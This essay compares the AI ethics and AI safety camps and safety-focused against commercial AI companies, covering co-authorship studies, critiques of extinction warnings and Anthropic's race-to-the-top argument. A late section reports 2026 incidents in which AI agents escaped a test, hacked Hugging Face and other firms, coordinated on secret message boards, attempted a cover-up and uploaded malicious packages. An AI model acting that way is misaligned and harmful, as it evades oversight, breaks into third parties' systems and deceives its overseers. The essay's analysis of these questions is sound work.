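# Ethics, Safety and Commerce in AI Development: Does Either Camp Serve the Public Better?

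## Two different splits, and what "better for the public" can mean

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Thousands of researchers inside and outside those companies study the harms these systems cause now or might cause later. Commentators usually sort the researchers into two camps. The AI ethics community studies harms from AI systems already in use, including problems with bias, labour, surveillance and accountability. The AI safety community studies how to keep increasingly capable AI from causing large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. The two camps have argued for years over which dangers deserve attention and money.

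Commentators also divide companies into safety-focused and commercial ones. A safety-focused company says it exists to reduce AI risk, however well its products sell; Anthropic is the usual example. A commercial developer justifies its work mainly by useful products, growth and competition. Both labels describe a company's stated purpose, which may differ from its behavior. The question of whether "either camp" serves the public better could therefore be about researchers or companies, and people who argue over it often switch between the two.

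### Researchers and their employers

The word "safety" causes much of the confusion, because it is both part of the name of a research field and how some companies describe themselves. A person can do AI safety research without working for a safety-focused company. In March 2023, for example, three researchers at DeepMind, then a sister company of Google, signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory, including their own, to stop training its largest models for six months, as The Decoder reported. Fortune (2023) also listed Emad Mostaque, who was running Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a signatory. Two months later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories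 at more than 350.

AI ethics researchers work inside companies too. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. Margaret Mitchell, who also oversaw ethical AI research at Google, later became chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, another AI company.

A company's label also doesn't show which harms it guards against. Most large developers now publish a framework that sets out which dangerous abilities in a model would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for racial or other discrimination. The ethics concerns are not confined to the least commercial firms, since one of the two exceptions it names is NVIDIA, which makes its money selling chips. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination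 at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee.

### Separate origins and an open quarrel

The AI ethics and AI safety research communities have different origins. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and its present membership largely to people who set out to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, say both fields consolidated in the mid-2010s. AI ethics gained momentum as deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. AI safety began with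 alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what people intend, and drew on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings about machines more intelligent than humans.

Those origins still shape how each side explains a failure. Suppose a hiring program gives women lower scores. A safety researcher is likely to say that its designers gave it the wrong objective, so it learned to imitate past decisions instead of finding good candidates. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask who chose to automate hiring using records of past decisions, whose interests that choice served, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

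For a while, some people expected the two kinds of work to come together. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction risk, opens by saying that no technical agenda known to its writers discussed that risk explicitly and at length. Its preface adds that many of the relevant principles have present-day analogues in safety and ethics, which could lead to fruitful collaboration.

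At the end of that year Gebru left Google. She and several colleagues had submitted a conference paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems that produce text in products like ChatGPT, and the company asked her to withdraw it. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) gives two accounts of what followed. Gebru said that Google fired her after she wrote to an internal mailing list accusing it of paying lip service to diversity. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. He also said the paper had ignored too much relevant research, including work on mitigating the problems it raised. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular. Within days more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her.

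Kahn describes a fight between an ethics researcher and a commercial employer, in which no AI safety researcher played a part. It belongs to the history of the research split because of how ethics researchers later remembered it. Bristow and colleagues record these researchers' complaint that companies punished people for raising present harms and now invest in the other camp's worries, or at least profess to share them. Silva gives an example of the attitude they resent. When *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field and a signatory of the extinction statement, about the risks in Gebru's paper, he replied that digital intelligence overtaking humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

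The quarrel became public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence. The institute called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Its first footnote lists "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that Google had asked Gebru to withdraw, directly above Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

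Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to the letter within days, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. But they called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype" that ignored worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They asked for rules forcing companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and for a say for the people AI systems affect most, such as migrants, content moderators and artists. Mitchell, one of the four listed authors, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

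Read side by side, the two texts overlap more than the tone suggests. The institute also asked for outside audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and new regulators. What divided the signatories from their critics was a factual question, whether out-of-control AI is a realistic prospect at all, and a political one, whether talk of it helps the companies. (The ethics critics' case that it does is a subject of its own.)

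### Who writes papers with whom

A public quarrel among a few dozen prominent people might not reflect what everyone else in the field thinks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between the two communities as a whole. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning in general, five on language processing, and three on ethics or trustworthy systems.

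To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking") and 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights"), and kept any paper that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught most of the relevant ones, but the false-positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. So they used a language model to filter out the irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

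The keywords then decided which side a paper was on. Its score is the number of safety matches divided by the number of all matches:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure" safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything between is mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Each author's score was calculated the same way, from all their papers combined.

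Roytburg and Miller next drew a network linking people who have written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of the links join people in the same camp. Random pairing would give about 50% for camps of these sizes, so the separation looks large.

However, the 83.1% figure does not seem to account for mixed authors, whose papers use both vocabularies and who make up 2,328 (51%) of the 4,564 authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of the safety authors' links and 68.2% of the ethics authors' links stay within the camp. Those two rates produce exactly 83.1% overall if every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. The calculation therefore appears either to omit the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one camp. The figure is good evidence that specialists mostly stay within their own camp, but poor evidence that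 everyone is a specialist.

Their abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections bridging the two fields, but the detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors leading from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration arises because a few people in any research network write with a great many others. The results on distance are also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, below the 21.5% expected by chance, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can.

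The gap Roytburg and Miller measured depends on the labels as much as on the arithmetic. Silva compared their labels for 4,317 of the same papers with a separate classification, also made by a language model, that used "safety" only for work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. The two schemes agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called safety met the narrower definition, and most of the rest were about the reliability of ordinary systems or about machine learning in general. Some of the gap is therefore between reliability engineers and fairness researchers, few of whom have any stake in the argument about extinction.

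Even with perfect labels, co-authorship cannot show who reads whom, who has changed their mind because of the other side, or who would support the same law. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this, and they also left out preprints, journals and company reports, where much safety work appears. People mostly write with colleagues who share their laboratory and methods, and differences in method alone divide these fields. In a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17, Bo and colleagues found that those with a technical background valued research on human subjects less than others did and worked across disciplines less often. So a safety engineer and an ethicist who does fieldwork might never write a paper together, even if they agreed about everything.

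### Shared problems and the false binary

The papers' topics give a different picture from their authorship. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. (Kasirzadeh also holds a post at Google DeepMind.) Only the ethics papers covered facial recognition or the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision, while mostly safety papers covered AI agents colluding or outsiders tampering with the reward signals from which an agent learns. But papers in both fields raised concerns about systems nobody can explain, results nobody can reproduce, and weak governance.

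The two camps approach these shared problems differently. On explanation, ethics researchers tend to ask what a person turned down by an automated system needs to know, while safety researchers try to work out what is happening inside the model. On governance, ethics researchers look for someone to hold liable, while safety researchers look for assurance that the system is robust. An earlier review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found that peer-reviewed safety research covers many risks besides extinction, over the whole life of a system. Silva's count is consistent with this, though Silva means it as a criticism. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or methods for controlling untrusted AI.

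Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field. It found that 95.4% of papers did so barely or not at all. Only 32 papers, under 1% of the total, openly tried to discredit the other side, and this was over four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers. These scores deserve some caution because their agreement with the two researchers' judgements was modest at first, and improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements. Still, the margin is wide enough that moderate error would not change the finding that the two communities mostly ignore each other in print.

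Bristow and colleagues go further and call the binary false. They argue that people disagree about AI on many questions, such as whether recent systems are a real leap, whether a few companies hold too much power, and whether it is dangerous to let anyone download a powerful model, and that these disagreements divide people into different groups. Plenty of people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Security specialists, open-source developers, regulators, investors and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible also belong to neither camp. One could also count three sides, as Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* does, with the third made up of people who talk about national security and competition with China.

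This seems right as a description of people, and the 51% of mixed authors support it, but the disagreement remains. Bristow and colleagues name one difference that drives many of the others. Safety researchers generally think that AI beyond human control will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Money spent preparing for it is prudent on the first view and close to wasted on the second. Goodwill can't settle that, and some ethics researchers reject trying to bridge the two camps at all.

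### Five tests of public benefit

"Better for the public" is vague enough for every group to claim it. The claim is easier to check when split into five questions, most of which the groups have raised themselves.

1. **Fewer present harms.** Do fewer people suffer discrimination, surveillance, exploitation or other injury from systems now in use because of what the group does?
2. **Lower catastrophic risk.** Does its work make mass-casualty misuse or loss of control less likely? Nobody can observe this directly, so the evidence is always about precautions and incentives.
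3. **Wide access to benefits.** Who gets to use the technology, at what price, and in which countries? Bristow and colleagues point out that fair global access fits neither research camp's agenda and gets little attention as a result.
4. **Dispersed power.** Does control over AI spread out, or does it collect in a few firms and governments?
5. **Accountability to outsiders.** Can people outside the companies find out what a company is doing, and make it stop or pay? A company's promise to behave well does not pass this test; a regulator or court that can enforce the promise might.

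Combining these tests into a single score requires deciding how much each one counts, and the two research communities would decide differently. Bristow and colleagues describe safety researchers' values as broadly utilitarian, aimed at protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics researchers give priority to the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Before looking at any evidence, someone with the safety researchers' outlook will care most about the second test, and someone with the ethics researchers' outlook will care most about the first.

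A single decision can also do well on some tests and badly on others. A commercial developer might publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. This does well on access, since a hospital or a university can run the model without paying the developer for each use. It also does well on dispersed power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote researchers who think open weights are probably essential protection against a company that reverses its strategy, because users keep their copies whatever it decides. But the same release may do badly on catastrophic risk, since the developer cannot take the model back from someone who uses it to plan an attack. A company that keeps its weights private has the opposite problem. Ethics and safety papers on open models disagree mainly about how much central control the danger of misuse can justify.

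## The ethics critics' case: extinction warnings serve the companies

Some writers in or close to AI ethics argue that warnings of extinction help the companies whose products they describe, a more serious charge than neglecting present harms. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They write that people who expect AI to kill everyone ("doomers") and people who expect it to bring abundance ("boosters") are "two sides of the same coin". In their view, both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and, if handled well, beneficial. Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, or even nonexistent.

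*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeated both passages that September for readers who wanted reassurance. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" (Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Within days Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, were calling for slower development.

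The claim that people who fear extinction treat AI as inevitable fits company leaders better than it fits the others. An executive who says that a worse company will build the technology if theirs doesn't is treating it as inevitable. But the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, which implies that it thought development could be stopped.

### Four claims inside the case

The critics tend to combine several accusations. These are easier to judge separately, because each needs different evidence and a reader could accept one while rejecting the rest.

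Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the warnings advertise the product, because a machine that could end the human race must be extraordinary and therefore worth an extraordinary investment. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Serazio (2026) makes the same point in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

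Good evidence for this would be investors or customers who pay more after hearing a warning, or company documents that plan the warnings as marketing. The critics' own statements about money are mixed. The Jacobin essay's caption says that the doomsaying hasn't hurt business, while Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, concedes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been turning up the rhetoric before selling shares to the public, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell them. Both claims may be true, but an explanation that fits either outcome needs other evidence, such as the companies' sales and lobbying records.

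**The warnings draw attention away from present harms and towards future ones.** Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing suspicious, since the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. The timing is weak evidence, because it can be explained at least as well by Coxon's resignation and a run of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. A proper test would compare how much concern or legislation present harms receive with and without the warnings. Experiments have tried to do this for individual readers.

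Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gives a version that no such experiment could refute, because it is about whose injuries count as urgent. In a passage quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people already face threats from these systems. She argues that waiting for a danger that reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that these threats "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person". Her argument holds against anyone who uses future risk as a reason to delay action on present harms, but not against someone who wants action on both.

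**Extinction warnings hide human responsibility behind the machine.** In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (October 2026), Gebru said that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable they are. She thinks these leaders want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Seymour makes the philosophical argument that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that whatever goals people see in it are human purposes built into its design. Saying that the model "wanted" something therefore leaves out the people who built it.

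Relevant evidence would be a case in which a company escaped a penalty, or won a legal exemption, by arguing that its system had acted on its own. Showing that people describe AI as autonomous isn't enough. The law in many places holds the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible precisely because the animal acts by itself, and legislators could treat the operator of an AI agent the same way.

**The warnings justify giving the same firms more money and authority.** Gebru told Duran that the warnings carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. Seymour gives a similar explanation for why people keep building something they give a 10% chance of killing everyone. "The risk is the justification", he writes, because conscientious developers can always say that less scrupulous ones would take their place. He adds that fear of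 AI was part of the reason OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind.

The political form of this claim is regulatory capture, in which firms turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers this a more immediate danger than the machines. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House at the end of that September. That is the kind of outcome the critics predicted. Still, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stood alongside Amodei at the announcement, and neither is known for warning about extinction. Voluntary rules suit companies that issue no warnings just as well. To show that the warnings themselves benefited the companies,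 one would have to find laws or contracts that favour the large developers, and show that lawmakers granted them because of the warnings.

None of the four claims requires anyone to be lying. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Lennard considers it a waste to speculate about what the executives believe. Gebru goes further, at least in the headline of the WIRED interview that Bender and colleagues recommend, which attributes to her the claim that the doom talk is "meant to distract us". The argument about effects is stronger than the one about intent because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone privately thinks, and a sincere employee's warning can raise a company's value as much as a cynical one can.

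### The TESCREAL critique

An older argument concerns the philosophies from which much of AI safety grew. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven of them:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism, an optimistic early branch of it;
- singularitarianism, which expects machines to improve themselves explosively;
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space;
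- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning;
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who don't exist yet.

The acronym began as a shortcut. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that one person such as Nick Bostrom had ties to most of the list, and that spelling out everyone's ties throughout a paper had become unmanageable. Gebru said she was mainly interested in eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human population by controlling who has children.

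The resulting paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. In it, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task, are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenics movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among those building AGI. In their view, the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

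Defenders of these philosophies reply that this criticism judges arguments by their origins. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* calls this the genetic fallacy and argues that, by the same reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The post also objects to grouping movements together on the basis of overlapping membership, because this lets a critic blame all of them for the views of one. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is at all informative.

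The objection succeeds against part of the critique. The usual argument for extinction risk is that training might give a machine a goal nobody intended, and that the machine would then have a reason to resist being switched off. Seymour sets out this argument before rejecting it. No step in it depends on ranking human beings, so whether it holds depends on how machines work, not on who first proposed it.

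History is more relevant to values. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, so the connection to enhancement is real, and a reader may fairly ask whose idea of a better humanity guides a movement that wants to protect the distant future. But the critics would need to show that an argument people make now contains the suspect assumption. Their last charge, that companies use "safety" to avoid accountability, doesn't depend on this history and could be checked against a company's conduct even if its founders had no connection to cosmism.

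### What the critics want instead

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system presumed to know everything. The reasoning comes from ordinary engineering. Developers can test a tool that transcribes one language against its purpose, but no test could cover every use of a general-purpose model. In Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), Gebru gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that builds tools for reviving language on a small budget. She also wants research funding from sources other than corporations and the military.

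For systems already in use, Gebru has long asked for documentation. She told The Markup that her paper *Datasheets for Datasets* grew out of her time as a circuit designer. The paper proposes that datasets come with written documentation, as electronic components do. Together with the enforcement of existing liability law and the disclosure rules that Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors requested, this would give an injured person evidence to take to court.

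Other critics think paperwork could replace reform. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. When President Truman's administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs, it promised them a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence look legitimate, and that reformers ended up modernising the police. Chen, who directs policy at the research institute Data & Society, fears that "safe AI" will likewise bring audits and reporting requirements without addressing the surveillance, taking of data and loss of workers' power that campaigners object to.

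The critics' newest demand is for limits on data centres. After the November 2026 US elections, Bender and Hanna welcomed the votes against new data centres in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They also criticised a federal bill on construction permits that opponents describe as a giveaway to the data-centre industry, and complained that leading Democrats were turning to "AI safety" grifters for advice.

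Of the five tests, these proposals do best on present harms and accountability. They are weaker on access, since a collection of small tools wouldn't do everything people now use general-purpose models for. They might also do well on extinction risk, though most of their supporters consider that risk imaginary. Companies train the largest models in very large data centres, so limiting their construction would slow the development of the most capable systems, as many people who fear extinction want. Both sides could therefore support the same moratorium, but for incompatible reasons.

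### A safety researcher who quit over military use

Alex Turner's career counts against the view that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and resigned after Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon. According to *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* (Kanchwala, 2026), he said the deal lacked safeguards against "killer robots" and mass surveillance, and he had spent months urging stronger restrictions. Around 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the deal. Turner's own account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, begins with people killed by immigration officers and Google's part in supplying immigration enforcement, subjects that clearly belong to the ethics tradition.

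In October 2026 Turner nonetheless put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He asked leading companies to slow their largest training runs. By then he had already left the company his warning might have helped, because of concerns about weapons and surveillance. His case can't show how extinction warnings affect public attention on average, but it does show that one person can hold both concerns, even with an estimate of extinction risk far above Hubinger's minimum.

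Part of Turner's account also supports the critics. He describes trying to mobilise prominent AI researchers at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he renames the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI" in one of his headings. If he is right, eminent people who speak readily about future catastrophe were reluctant to confront a government and a company over a present decision, as Whittaker's complaint would lead us to expect.

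A person can also reject the extinction scenario without suspecting the motives of those who believe it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does so in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He considers the constant attention to such "fantasies" harmful, but he defends Coxon against personal attacks and values the glimpse Coxon gave of what people inside the companies think. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) introduces Coxon as having spent "all of four months" at Anthropic. Marcus points out that Coxon had worked at OpenAI for more than two years before that.

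### The critics' view of AI and the events of 2026

Much of the case rests on a low estimate of what AI can do. If the systems are merely faulty text generators, the warnings are false, and it is natural to look for a motive behind them. The summer's incidents make that estimate hard to maintain. In late July, as Futrelle recounts, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face. The company brought in independent researchers, who found that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had built secret message boards, where they left tens of thousands of messages and planned the break-in and an attempted cover-up.

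Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had broken into four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one. Outside researchers also traced an attack on RubyGems, a widely used store of software code, to OpenAI's agents. They said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but called their actions "benign", which a company trying to advertise the danger of its product would be unlikely to do.

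Bender and colleagues recommend an article by Eryk Salvaggio that disputes the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment", but disputing the phrase does not change what happened to Hugging Face. Seymour's thermostat comparison has the same problem, because whether agents have anything inside them that deserves the word "goal" makes little difference to the company whose servers they are entering. Seymour says that a language model is a fixed function with no active persistence over time, but agents that write their plans on a message board have a memory outside the model and can carry a plan from one run to the next.

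None of this proves that extinction is likely. Futrelle himself says that the agents displayed no superhuman intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated, judged the incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but that is only her estimate, and there has been no takeover to compare it with. Gebru is also still right that the systems are unreliable, since an agent that attacks a bystander during a test is highly unreliable. But she and the other critics are wrong to assume that an unreliable system can't also be powerful.

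If AI is more capable than the critics estimate, the advertising claim is much weaker. A company that calls a powerful product powerful may profit from it but isn't deceiving anyone, so the complaint becomes one about conflict of interest. The claim about attention becomes a dispute over how to divide effort between two real dangers. Bender and Hanna's statement that there is no evidence at all for the doomers' scenarios looks wrong, although their objection to calling AI inevitable is unaffected.

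The other two claims get stronger. The more an agent can do without instructions, the more it matters that someone is held responsible when it does harm, and the more tempting "the model did it" becomes as an excuse. The same goes for authority. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why, whether or not AI will cause extinction, private companies should have such power over the future. Futrelle, who thinks the danger is real, wants governments to regulate aggressively. Someone who believes in extinction risk has, if anything, more reason than Gebru to oppose letting the companies write their own rules.

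## The case for safety-focused companies at the frontier

Safety-focused companies build the technology they warn about. They accept the danger that the ethics critics doubt, and conclude that careful people should be among those building the most capable models. Anthropic gave an early version of the argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Amodei gave the current one in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It rests on four premises:

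1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how.
3. A company needs frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available, to study their dangers, attract the best researchers and influence the rules.
4. Rivals then copy the careful company's good practices.

Amodei concludes that by working this way, Anthropic could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. The evidence for this can only be indirect, because no one can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

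### Reasons for taking part

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the one it expected. Amodei adds that if careful developers abstain, authoritarian states may get the technology first. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that Anthropic argues against pausing alone because doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the missing wider deliberation.

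The argument for safety-focused companies at the frontier depends on something close to the claim that others would build powerful AI just as soon without Anthropic. Otherwise, the company's own work brings the danger nearer. Because Anthropic is one of the leaders, this claim is harder to believe than the claim that someone will build powerful AI eventually.

On the second premise, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on developers' choices, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In his view, a developer's safeguards determine whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon. The risk of losing control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right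 choices. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts this. He thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, a careful company can still reduce the danger, but by much less than Amodei hopes.

Anthropic argues for working on frontier models because the hardest problems may appear only as models become more capable. People may fail to spot bad decisions by systems more able than themselves, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Some dangers, such as successful deception, might arise only once a system understands its own situation. Anthropic therefore feared that research on models far behind the frontier would go much too slowly.

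This shows that frontier models are useful for safety research, but not that safety researchers have to build them. Some of Anthropic's early successes in interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, came from studying small language models. Outsiders can also study the largest models if a developer lets them in. Six evaluators from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But they needed Anthropic's agreement, whereas a company that builds its own models can study them without anyone's permission.

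In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. He also says other companies are coming to accept Anthropic's positions. Anthropic's support for those bills is on the public record, but how much difference it made is harder to establish.

Anthropic said its safety techniques would make the most difference if AI safety is neither easy nor close to impossible. If it is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whatever the company does. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic's job is to show this and warn the world, so that dangerous systems can be stopped from being built. That would be awkward for a frontier company, which would have to persuade the world to give up something it sells and has helped to advance. Anthropic said it should act as though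 safety might be close to impossible until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

When *Core Views* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why Anthropic had released its chatbot, Claude, to the public, since this seemed likely only to intensify the race. The reader thought the company should say so if the purpose was to pay for research. Another reason, according to the race-to-the-top argument, is that a company without a product can put little commercial pressure on its rivals.

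### How a race to the top would work

Amodei says that a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition push other companies to adopt them. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The simplest way for Anthropic to influence other developers is to publish a safety technique that they then copy. Outsiders can check for this by looking for the technique in rivals' papers, but they would also have to ask why a rival wanted it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes a model better behaved and also easier to sell, so a rival could adopt it purely for profit. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety researchers often debated whether developing this method "really" was safety research, and said it believed that it was.

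Anthropic says that its responsible scaling policy, released in September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind. By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 frontier companies had committed to safety plans. This order of events fits Amodei's theory. However, governments were also pressing for such plans, and 16 companies made their commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The dates alone don't show whether companies were following Anthropic's example or responding to governments. Companies that imitate each other can also copy each other's omissions, such as the missing triggers for discrimination.

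Amodei emphasizes recruitment most. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He names no company, practice or number of cases, so for now the only evidence is his word. Someone could test the claim by interviewing the candidates and recruiters at the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that other companies may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise it.

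Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This would be easier to verify, since large customers could publish their safety requirements and journalists already publish comparisons. It would also help to know how often customers paid more, or accepted a weaker model, for safety. Amodei compares all these pressures to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate them because they are implicit and decentralised. He may be right, but the same qualities also make the pressures hard for anyone outside the companies to measure.

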